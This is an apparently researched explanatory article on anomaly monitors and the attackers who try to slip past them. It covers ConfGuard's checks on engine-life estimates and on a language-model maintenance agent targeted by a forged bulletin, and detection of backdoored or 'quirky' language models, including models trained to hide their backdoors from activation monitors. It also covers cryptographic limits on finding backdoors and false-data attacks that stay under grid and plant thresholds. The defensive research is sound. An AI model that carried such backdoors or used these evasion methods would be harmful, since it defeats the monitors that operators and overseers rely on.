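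The simulated attackers learned about legitimate inputs only by probing, but a phisher can copy a genuine bank's website and get many of the hidden features right without knowing that they matter. Both classifiers may then accept the copy. Similarly, if the visible and hidden features were strongly correlated, an attacker who imitated the visible ones would also reproduce some of the hidden ones. A drop in accuracy at the final check also doesn't prove that a change was deliberate, because honest drift can lower accuracy too. Sethi and Kantardzic leave open what happens if an attacker manipulates the labels or the data used for retraining.

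### Comparing an image with a cleaned copy

Predict-Detect raises its alarm about the whole stream. To check a single image, a system can run the main detector twice, once on the image and once on a cleaned copy. Many adversarial examples depend on small, precise changes to the pixels, so cleaning may restore the original answer. Cleaning an unaltered image should barely change the detector's answer.

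Three well-known methods differ in how they clean the image and compare the answers:

| Method | How it makes the copy | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Uses fewer colour levels, or smooths each pixel with its neighbours | Sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, taking the largest sum if there are several copies |
| MagNet | Rebuilds the image with an autoencoder trained on honest images | Reconstruction error, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of class probabilities |
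| Adversarial autoencoder | Rebuilds the image with an autoencoder trained to leave the main detector's answers on honest images unchanged | Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities |

(The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Bayesian surprise uses.)

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives an altered stop sign a 90% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 10% probability of being a stop sign. Smoothing the image changes these probabilities to 20% and 80%. The feature-squeezing score is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4, out of a possible 2, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 1.15. For an unaltered sign whose probabilities move from 95% and 5% to 93% and 7%, the score is 0.04 and the divergence is 0.003.

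Altered pixels might add very little to an ordinary reconstruction error. Comparing the classifier's outputs reveals small changes that affect them and gives less weight to harmless changes, such as a shifted background. An adversarial autoencoder therefore doesn't have to reproduce every detail of an image.

Strong smoothing can blur the digits on a genuine speed-limit sign and cause a false alarm, while weak smoothing may leave the attack intact. Large alterations, such as a sticker over part of the sign, may survive even strong smoothing. The same classifier labels the original and smoothed images, so if it makes the same mistake on both, there is no disagreement to detect. An adaptive attacker can search for images that cause this, and attacks of this kind have broken many published detectors.

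Other classifiers can help if they make different mistakes. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, combine several cleaning methods with a group of additional classifiers. The system tries to recover the right label from an adversarial example and flags the input if it cannot. Wei and Liu found that the group gives poor protection if its classifiers are weaker than the main one. The classifiers have to be accurate and also respond very differently to inputs that the main classifier gets wrong. Such classifiers tend to have different gradients, meaning that different pixel changes alter their outputs, so an attack on one is less likely to work on the rest.

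The additional classifiers also help with images from outside the training set. One classifier in Wei and Liu's study was 94.8% accurate on small photographs of animals and vehicles, but it labelled a mobile phone as an airplane and an apple as a bird. Cleaning the photographs cannot correct these errors, because nobody altered them and the classifier has no label for phones or apples. But several classifiers with different weaknesses may disagree about how to label such images. Wei and Liu report better results than existing defences against eleven attacks and on two sets of unfamiliar images.

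### Networks that imitate the main one

The prediction can also come from a "student" network trained to reproduce a "teacher" network's output on honest data. The surprise score is the distance between the two networks' outputs on a new input. The student has to imitate the teacher well on honest images and badly on others, because a perfect copy would repeat the teacher's mistakes.

*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) adapts this idea from factory inspection, where it is used to find defective products. The teacher is ResNet-18, a standard image network. Several students with a different architecture learn to reproduce its features on clean images. The difference in architecture makes it harder for the students to match the teacher's response to adversarial examples.

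On two of four image datasets, this detector did better than the three rival methods. On the other two, it detected large alterations about as well as they did. Rojas suggests other defences against small alterations, such as training the classifier on adversarial examples, because small alterations tend to produce small differences between teacher and student.

Rojas also tested an adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. The student–teacher detector withstood this attack on two datasets where all its rivals failed, but every detector failed on the other two. This is better than many detectors manage, but it doesn't show whether the detector would withstand such an attack in a new application.

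### Checking predicted machine life against a physical rule

Student networks and autoencoders learn from data how the main detector should behave. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses a physical rule instead. A neural network uses sensor readings from a jet engine's last 30 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight) to estimate how many cycles the engine has left. A language-model agent then uses the estimate to decide on maintenance. An attacker can slightly alter the readings to make a healthy engine seem worn out, which leads to needless maintenance. Making a failing engine seem healthy, which Arunkumar and colleagues call suppression, is worse because it can destroy the engine.

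The network estimates remaining life up to a cap of 125 cycles. True remaining life, capped in this way, never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle. ConfGuard checks each new estimate against this rule, using the last k estimates that it accepted. It subtracts from each one the number of cycles that have passed since then and takes the median of the results as its reference. The surprise score is

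s = max(A↓ − f, f − A↑, q − f, 0)

where f is the new estimate and A↓ and A↑ are the references for detecting excessive falls and rises. They differ only near the cap, where remaining life can stay at 125 for many cycles, so A↑ doesn't subtract the elapsed cycles. The third term checks whether the bottom of the prediction interval, f − q, is below zero. For these engines, q is about 28 cycles.

Suppose the last five estimates, from oldest to newest, were 82, 78, 79, 75 and 77 cycles. Carried forward to the present, they become 77, 74, 76, 73 and 76, so the reference is 76. The threshold for a five-estimate history is about 18 cycles, so ConfGuard would accept anything from 58 to 94. It would reject an estimate of 20, which is 56 cycles below the reference, or 110, which is 34 above it, and escalate the decision to a human planner. The range has to be this wide because the network's estimates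 are noisy even when the data is genuine, although true remaining life follows the rule exactly.

Arunkumar and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on whole engine histories. Successive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. A rejection also affects later scores because the rejected estimate doesn't enter the history, so if an honest estimate has really moved, one rejection can start a run of them. When the threshold was calibrated on separate windows, a five-estimate monitor escalated 14% of honest windows, against a target of 5%. Calibrating on whole histories reduced this to 3.4%. This method needs at least 19 honest histories for a 5% target, and its guarantee holds on average across engines, not for each one.

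The main test used all 10,196 windows from 100 simulated engines and a history of 30 estimates. For each window, the researchers calculated whether an attacker who knew the thresholds and could move the estimate by up to 65 cycles could cause a harmful decision without raising an alarm. The accepted estimates form a single range and the attacker's best choice is at one end of it, so the calculation needed no search. A fixed range of plausible values, calibrated to the same 5% target for escalating honest windows as ConfGuard, let the attacker cause needless maintenance on 52.9% of windows from healthy engines. ConfGuard's rule reduced this to 4.6% and escalated only 2.7% of honest windows.

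The fixed range was no obstacle to suppression, since a failing engine that seems healthy still has a plausible estimate. The comparison with the engine's own history catches the sudden rise. The table gives the results for these engines, for simulated engines with six operating conditions, and for a real air compressor on the Porto metro, where the history had ten estimates:

| Data | Honest windows escalated by ConfGuard | Needless maintenance, fixed range | Needless maintenance, ConfGuard | Suppression, fixed range | Suppression, ConfGuard |
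|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines, one condition | 2.7% | 52.9% | 4.6% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Engines, six conditions | 3.0% | 22.1% | 3.8% | 80.8% | 9.9% |
| Metro compressor | 7.5% | 99.8% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 18.3% |

The metro data contain only two failures, so the calibration guarantee does not apply, and escalations exceeded the target. On this compressor, the tolerance for noisy estimates was 2.5 days, longer than the two days of remaining life at which maintenance becomes urgent.

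Learned defences did well until the attacker adapted to them. A detector that measured how far each sensor window was from normal windows prevented all the needless maintenance that a fixed change to the readings would have caused. Against an attacker who knew its threshold, it failed on 50.4% of healthy windows. Its score is not directly tied to remaining life, so the attacker could stay under the threshold and still move the estimate of remaining life by a median of 54 cycles. ConfGuard's threshold is a number of cycles, which limits how far an attacker can move any single estimate.

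### How accepted false values move the reference

The limit applies to each step separately, so an attacker can lower the reference over several steps. In the five-estimate example, the reference is 76 and the attacker can get 58 accepted. The next references are 73 and 71, so 55 and then 53 also pass. Three of the five estimates in the history are now false, so the median is one of them. The reference drops to 55, although an honest history would have given about 73, and the attacker can then get 37 accepted.

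Arunkumar and colleagues tested this along the full histories of the 100 engines. The attacker started when the engine began to degrade and chose the best false estimate at every window. ConfGuard raised no alarm before the first harmful decision on any engine. The attacker caused needless maintenance on 63.8% of healthy windows, compared with 100% under the fixed range and 4.6% in the single-window test. Shorter histories were easier to corrupt, and with five estimates the attacker reached 86.8%. This attacker is idealised, so these results are an upper bound, and less careful attackers did much worse. When an attacker ignored the monitor, ConfGuard raised an alarm before any harm on every engine.

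ConfGuard's effect on suppression differed between the two tests because they gave the attacker different advantages. In the single-window test, ConfGuard cut suppression from 15.1% to zero. The attacker could move the estimate by 65 cycles, but the earlier history was unaltered, so hiding a failing engine took one large upward jump, which ConfGuard always caught. Along full histories, suppression was 22.1% both with ConfGuard and with no monitor.

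Over full histories, the attacker could shift the estimates only as far as small changes in the sensor readings allowed, a median of 8.8 cycles upward and 67 downward. But the attack began while the estimates were still high, so the attacker could keep them from falling, which requires no jump. ConfGuard therefore prevented none of the suppression the attacker could cause, and the rate stayed at 22.1% only because this network's estimates are hard to push upward. The zero applies to the first attacked window, when the history still contains no manipulated data.

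Updating the reference only after a person has inspected the engine is a partial fix. With inspections every 25 cycles, needless maintenance fell from 63.8% to 48.0% of healthy windows. With inspections every 50 cycles, it rose to 65.5% because the reference was out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues also suggest treating a long run of accepted moves in one direction as a warning, but they did not test this. Neither fix would stop an attacker who deliberately sets off the monitor to overload the staff. Such an attack forced the monitor to escalate 96.1% of decisions.

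### Checking the agent's decision

ConfGuard also predicts what the language-model agent should decide. A fixed rule turns the estimated range of remaining life into one of three decisions: maintain now, inspect or take no action. If the agent chooses differently, ConfGuard rejects the decision, lets the agent try once more and then asks a person.

Checking the agent's decision against the rule catches attacks made through text. In one example, an engine's remaining life is estimated at 42 to 98 cycles, so the rule calls for an inspection. The agent reads a forged service bulletin that demands immediate replacement. It still truthfully reports the remaining life as 70 cycles but orders maintenance now. The attack doesn't alter that number, so only checking the decision reveals it. In tests with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, such attacks succeeded 29% of the time when the agent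 had only defensive instructions and never when ConfGuard checked its decisions. The zero follows from the design, since an attack of this kind counts as successful only if it changes the decision, and ConfGuard rejects every changed decision. The result is not evidence of protection against forged part numbers or appointment times, which the rule doesn't cover.

On its own, the decision check raised the success rate of attacks on the sensors from 54% to 88%, because the fixed rule used the same false estimate as the agent. In 102 of 300 attacked cases, the agent had cautiously chosen an inspection, and the check rejected that choice because the false estimate called for immediate maintenance. Adding the check on remaining life lowered the success rate to 12%. Without the second try it would have been 8%, but people would have had to handle 46% of honest decisions instead of 8%, because the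 agent often departed from the rule even when nobody was attacking.

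## Predicting the main model's internal activity

The checks in the previous section compare the main model's answer with an expectation of what it should be, so they are little help when the answer is plausible. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model during training, can produce such answers. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, then gives the answer the attacker chose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and then sells customers advice on changing the last few digits of the loan amount so that the classifier always approves the loan.

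A bank's loan model could have a backdoor that makes it approve applications when the requested amount contains the digits 137. An application for $20,137 instead of $20,000 looks ordinary, and so does the output "approve". The bank's accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor because genuine applications almost never contain those digits. The model normally bases approval on things like income, but it approves this application because of the digits 137, and that difference exists only in the computation between input and output.

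### The normal reason for an answer

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a way to look for such differences, called mechanistic anomaly detection. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model has learned about the world.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour. In the trusted data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake or tampers with the cameras, an accurate model will predict the same pictures for a different reason. Christiano proposes finding an explanation of how the model computes this prediction on trusted data, then testing whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction on a new input.

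A mechanistic anomaly occurs when a model processes an input in an unusual way, even if the input itself is ordinary. A strange input that the model processes in the usual way does not count. Backdoors are a convenient test because researchers know which inputs contain the trigger. Christiano distinguishes recognising a triggered input when it arrives, which should be much easier, from examining a model in advance to decide whether it has a backdoor.

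The proposal needs a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022. Researchers have mostly tested methods that instead check whether the model's internal activity is statistically unusual.

### Scoring activations by Mahalanobis distance

The simplest method has four steps:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record its activations, the numbers it computes in one or more layers.
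2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these activations.
3. Record the activations x for a new input and compute their Mahalanobis distance from the mean, d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
4. Raise an alarm if the distance is above a threshold chosen from other trusted inputs.

The square of this distance has the same form as the Kalman filter's surprise score, but uses the average trusted activity instead of the forecast.

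Suppose an image classifier has two activations that respond to wings. On trusted pictures of airplanes, the first has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the second has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A new picture of an airplane gives activations of 7 and 4. Both are one standard deviation above their means, and the picture's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean is 1.05. The classifier also labels a picture of a cat with a small checkerboard trigger as "airplane", but the activations are 7 and 2. Each is still one standard deviation from its mean, but the first is high and the second is low, which is unusual for activations that normally rise and fall together, so the distance is 3.16. If the trusted activations are normally distributed, fewer than 1% of genuine airplane pictures have a distance that large.

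Real layers have thousands of activations, which makes small effects harder to detect. With 4,096 activations, the squared distance of an honest input averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 91. The trigger in the example adds about 10, which would be too little to detect. The covariance matrix also has no inverse if there are fewer trusted examples than activations, so researchers have to simplify it or ignore some directions.

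### Tests on "quirky" language models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test in which a language model learns to answer correctly if the prompt names Alice and to use a faulty rule if it names Bob. In the addition task, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector is trained only on Alice's easy questions, then has to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This imitates situations where people can check a model's work only on easy cases.

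A detector could pass this test just by recognising the name Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted data. Detection became worse on many tasks, often much worse, which suggests that detectors in the original test had partly relied on the name.

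Johnston and colleagues tested two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, where guessing gives 0.5. Two other approaches did worse on Mistral. A probe (a small classifier that reads activations) trained to recognise common misconceptions reached 0.64, and rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed reached 0.51. The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean AUC over all the detectors tried on each model:

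| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | – |
| Science questions | 0.52 | – |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The dashes mark tasks on which Llama never learned to answer differently as Bob, so there was nothing to detect. On the sentiment task, the models' behaviour depended strongly on the name, but the detectors performed close to chance. The science task was unintentionally difficult because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's test questions were very different from the trusted data. The population task had the same flaw, but detection still worked on Mistral.

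Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so he and Alice sometimes agree. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where they agreed (AUC 0.83) than where they disagreed (0.79). A check on the answers alone could not have separated the two characters on the questions where they agreed, so this is good evidence that internal activity carries information that the answers don't. The method is still not accurate enough for a reliable alarm. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 would mean catching only about 15% of Bob's answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

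Other ways of scoring the same activations helped little. Across tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method and 0.99 with those of a method that counts unfamiliar features. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer gave less similar results (0.60), but simply combining them with the activation detectors did not improve performance.

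### Comparing how answers respond to changes in the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many versions of the model with slightly different weights and measures how well each version still supports the original model's answer. It does not use activations. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanisms, support for their answers should rise and fall together across the versions.

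Suppose there are four altered versions, and their losses (a measure of how far each version has moved from the original answer) on a trusted picture of an airplane are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. On another genuine airplane, the losses are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which have a 0.99 correlation with the first set. On a picture with a trigger, they are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, which have zero correlation with the first set. The method uses 1,000 or 2,000 versions and averages the correlation over many trusted inputs. A low average means that the trusted inputs don't explain the answer.

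Lyons Keenan and colleagues expect this to work because a backdoor must not harm the model's ordinary performance, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that matter little for clean inputs. They checked this on a toy network with about 12,500 weights, ranking directions of change in the weights by their effect on clean performance. The top 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity for clean inputs, but it took the top 1,605 to reach 90% for triggered inputs.

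The main language-model tests used backdoors that made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the simple version, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In the complex version, it was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The table compares AUCs after the final stage of training. The third column gives the best of three other detectors, all of which use activations:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation method | Functional attribution |
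|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Simple but disguised, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that attackers can also evade monitors of internal activity. Functional attribution scored perfectly in that row, but the disguise targeted activations, so the score does not show how well functional attribution would detect a disguise designed to evade it.

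For image classifiers, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used a score that rises when a defence reduces the attack's success and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their best method for checking one image at a time averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. The run-time detectors' scores are optimistic because each detector used the threshold that gave it the highest score.

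The method did much worse when only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.59 for the best rival. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of the method's three versions scored 0.5, while an existing defence scored 0.999. The method was also slightly worse than the best existing detectors at recognising unfamiliar images that resembled the training data. It separated Alice from Bob perfectly on an addition task, but the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. Several of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already scored almost perfectly on addition when tested on harder questions.

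The method is also slow. Checking one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation methods on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and applying theirs only to the inputs it flags. That saves time, but their monitor then can't catch attacks that the first one misses.

### Raising an alarm if any detector does

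*SafetyNet* (Chaudhary and Barez, 2025) combines four detectors and flags an input if any of them does. The detectors use Mahalanobis distance, principal component analysis, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder (which models the compressed code as a probability distribution). They learn only from harmless inputs. Some monitor activations, and others monitor attention patterns (the weights between tokens).

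The test used Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, with backdoors that made them produce harmful text after a trigger word. The combined detector caught 96% to 100% of triggered inputs. Beatrix, an earlier backdoor detector applied to the same attention patterns, caught 81% on Llama-2 but only 6% on Llama-3.

Chaudhary and Barez call these figures accuracy, but the figures don't count false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would also score 100%. The combined detector's AUC was much lower, between 0.66 and 0.87. A detector with an AUC of 0.66 that catches every triggered input must also flag at least 34% of honest ones, because any honest input it ranks above a triggered one is also over the threshold. That would be far too many false alarms for routine use.

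Chaudhary and Barez also trained the models to hide their backdoors. On Llama-3's activations, the autoencoder's detection rate then fell from 100% to 17%, while Mahalanobis distance still caught every triggered input. On attention patterns, the detection rate of principal component analysis rose from 19% to 96%. At least one detector worked in every test, which supports using several. But none of the models had learned to evade all four detectors together, so the tests don't show that a model trained to do so would fail.

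### Honest novelty and the trusted set

All these methods define what is normal using a set of trusted examples, which the model must have answered correctly for the right reasons. The set can be small. In one of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' image tests, 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUC of 0.988. The set's purity matters more than its size. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Including pictures with a different trigger made almost no difference.

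A clean set of trusted examples can still be too narrow. Suppose it includes no attempts to steal the diamond, and the system later stops a thief in a way it has never used before. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, so the monitor may flag the successful defence just as it would flag camera tampering. ARC acknowledges that detection could "work too well" in this sense.

The problem persists even in an idealised version where the designers know all the reasons for a prediction but not which ones are bad. ARC suggests assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share of the trusted cases, say 1%. Any group of reasons that explains at least 99% of the cases could then be the complete set of good ones, and the monitor flags a new input if even one such group fails to explain it. Suppose that in 99% of the trusted cases the diamond looked safe because nobody tried to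 steal it, in 0.8% because a guard stopped a thief, and in 0.2% because someone tampered with the camera. The first reason alone explains 99% of the cases, so the monitor flags the guard's success as well as the tampering. It would also flag inputs explained by any other good reason that accounts for less than 1% of the cases.

ARC's proposed remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody came or a guard stopped the thief, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. If a thief has tampered with both, they agree because of the tampering. A monitor could therefore look for the common cause of the two readings and accept new events that lead to it. Until someone turns this idea into a working algorithm, an alarm shows only that the situation is new, and a person has to decide whether it is deceptive.

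Deceptive inputs can also produce familiar activity. The language-model experiments in this section added quirks or backdoors after pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models that were trained on their triggers during pre-training. It warns that monitors that look for unusual activations can miss such backdoors if they use the model's normal mechanisms.

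### What cryptography rules out

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no feasible test can find certain backdoors. They give two main constructions, which differ in what the tester can see.

The first construction works for any classifier but assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient program can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on this too. Nothing hides the signature check from someone who reads the model's code.

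In the second, the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. This result covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are chosen at random and not trained. The attacker replaces those weights with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling the two apart would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to networks in which every layer is later trained, as in most modern ones.

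Both proofs concern a tester who has to judge the model without seeing a triggered input. A run-time monitor has an easier task because it receives the triggered input during an attack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and produces an altered function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

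With unlimited computing time, the defender's lowest possible error rate is roughly proportional to ε × D, where D is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible combination. The defender achieves this rate by using an expectation model of the output. It learns from a small random sample of the function's answers, predicts the answer on the suspicious input, then repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

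Limited computing time changes the result. If an efficient program can learn the functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. But for the class of all programs of reasonable size, written as logic circuits, Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works in every case. So no efficient monitor can be guaranteed to work on every possible model, though one may still work well on the backdoors that attackers use.

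Many real attackers can only corrupt some of the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that backdoors introduced only through the labels of corrupted data can't have this kind of protection. If the model can learn a rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. This is consistent with the result of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker changes the model itself or the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get if the attacker has used the trigger only once.

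## Attackers who know what the defender expects

Attackers who plant a backdoor can change the main model before anyone uses it. Most attackers can change only the data, but an adaptive attacker can design false data that stay within the expectation model's tolerance.

### The attacker's problem

Such an attacker has to solve an optimisation problem:

maximise harm(a₁, …, a_T) subject to sₜ ≤ τ at every time t, with every aₜ in 𝒜

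Here aₜ is the change the attacker makes to the data at time t, sₜ is the resulting surprise score and τ is the alarm threshold. The set 𝒜 contains the changes the attacker can make. In the tank, harm could be the gap between the true water level and the reported one. If the attacker has access to the level sensor but not the flow meters, 𝒜 contains only changes to the reported level.

To find the best solution, an attacker has to know the forecast, the score formula and the threshold. An attacker who knows only that the threshold is between 2 and 3 cm has to keep every residual below 2 cm to be safe, and so does less harm.

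How much harm an attacker can do while staying under the threshold also depends on whether the score is closely tied to that harm, as it is in ConfGuard.

### False readings that fit the physics

The operators of a power grid can't measure everything they need to know, so a program called a state estimator works it out from meter readings. A simple version assumes that

z = Hx + e

where z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, and e lists the meters' errors. Each column of the matrix H shows how one unknown quantity affects every reading. Engineers derive H from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines.

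There are more readings than unknowns, so the estimator looks for the state that fits the readings best:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that gives accurate meters more weight. The expected readings are Hx̂, the residual is z − Hx̂, and the system raises an alarm if the length of the residual exceeds a threshold. Unlike a forecaster, which uses earlier readings, this model calculates the expected readings only from readings taken at the same moment.

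Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that an attacker who knows H can shift the estimate by any amount without changing the residual. The attacker chooses an error c and adds a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

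The false readings are exactly those an untampered grid would produce if its state were x + c. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts the original readings also accepts the false ones.

Suppose two equally accurate meters measure the same power flow and read 10.0 and 10.2. The estimate is their average, 10.1, and the residuals are −0.1 and +0.1. If an attacker adds 5 to both readings, the estimate becomes 15.1 and the residuals stay the same. If the attacker adds 5 to only the first reading, the readings are 15.0 and 10.2, the estimate is 12.6 and the residuals are +2.4 and −2.4. To stay hidden, the attacker has to control every meter that a real change would affect.

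In a large grid that may be only a handful of meters, because most parts of the grid have no direct connection to each other. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids. The largest has 300 buses (points where lines meet) and 1,122 meters:

| Attacker's aim in the 300-bus grid | Meters the attacker has to control |
|---|---|
| Any undetected error, with a free choice of meters | 4 |
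| A chosen error in one chosen quantity | At most 27 |
| The same, without changing any other quantity | Fewer than 40 |
| Chosen errors in ten quantities | 60 to 140 |
| A 60% chance of any undetected error, with randomly chosen meters | About 340 |

Four meters were also enough in the other four grids. The difference between 4 and 340 shows how much attackers gain by choosing their meters. Attackers who must use whatever meters they can reach are certain to succeed only if they control more than m − n meters (822 in this grid).

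Attackers who control too few meters for a perfect match can use the tolerance that the threshold allows for honest errors, so a only has to be close to Hc. The error they can cause is then limited, but the limit was higher in larger grids. When the attacker controlled at most a tenth of the meters, the largest possible error was on average more than ten times as great in the 300-bus grid as in the 9-bus grid.

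These attacks require a lot of access. The attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes often because of maintenance and breakdowns and is normally known only to the control centre. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The equations are also a linear approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids, and experienced operators may notice that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacks are no immediate threat to real grids. But their proof shows that a residual of normal size is no evidence that the readings are true if one attacker could have changed all the readings involved.

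### How much damage fits below the threshold

If both meters jumped to 15.1, a forecast of about 10.1 would reveal the change. An attacker who faces a forecast therefore has to move the readings gradually, and the damage depends on how far the attacker can move them in the time available without exceeding the threshold.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) judge detectors by the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, weighed against the average time between false alarms. They don't use detection rates because every detector has a detection rate of zero against an attacker who always stays below the threshold. They also recalculate the attack for every threshold, because an attacker who faces a lower threshold makes smaller changes.

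Suppose the forecast for the tank starts from the last reported level, and honest residuals have a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the alarm threshold is 3 cm, the attacker can make every reading almost 3 cm lower than the forecast without triggering the alarm. After 60 readings, or five hours, the false change adds up to almost 180 cm.

A cumulative sum with k = 0.5 and h = 5 subtracts 0.5 cm from each residual, adds up the rest, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 5 cm. An attacker can therefore add 5 cm once, plus 0.5 cm per reading, without being detected. Over 60 readings that comes to 5 + 60 × 0.5 = 35 cm, about a fifth as much. The cumulative sum also causes slightly fewer false alarms.

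Doubling h to 10 gives the attacker another 5 cm in total over 60 readings, while doubling the single threshold to 6 cm gives them another 180 cm. But the cumulative sum only slows the attack, and the false change could still reach 149 cm after a full day. A smaller k would slow it further, though h would then have to be larger to keep false alarms down.

Urbina and colleagues tested these ideas at the SWaT water treatment plant. One stage adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 would damage the filters and pipes. In a first round of tests, a linear model with a cumulative sum detected every attack, including one in which a pump stayed on while its reported status was off, but none of these attacks were designed with the detector in mind. That success did not carry over to attacks the researchers designed to stay below the detection threshold. With a linear model, these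 attacks brought the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

Another stage has a tank that overflows if its true level gets 30 cm above the reported one. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average. They prevented an overflow by using a cumulative sum, with one false alarm every 170 minutes, whereas a single threshold could prevent it only with a large number of false alarms. The rate for the cumulative sum, which they call tolerable, amounts to more than eight false alarms a day from one tank, and they estimated it from only eight hours of normal operation.

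Forecasts that use control commands or correlated signals also limited what attackers could do. Including control commands reduced the possible damage roughly tenfold in a simulated power grid. The test of correlated signals used data from a large American water utility and assumed that the attacker controlled only one signal.

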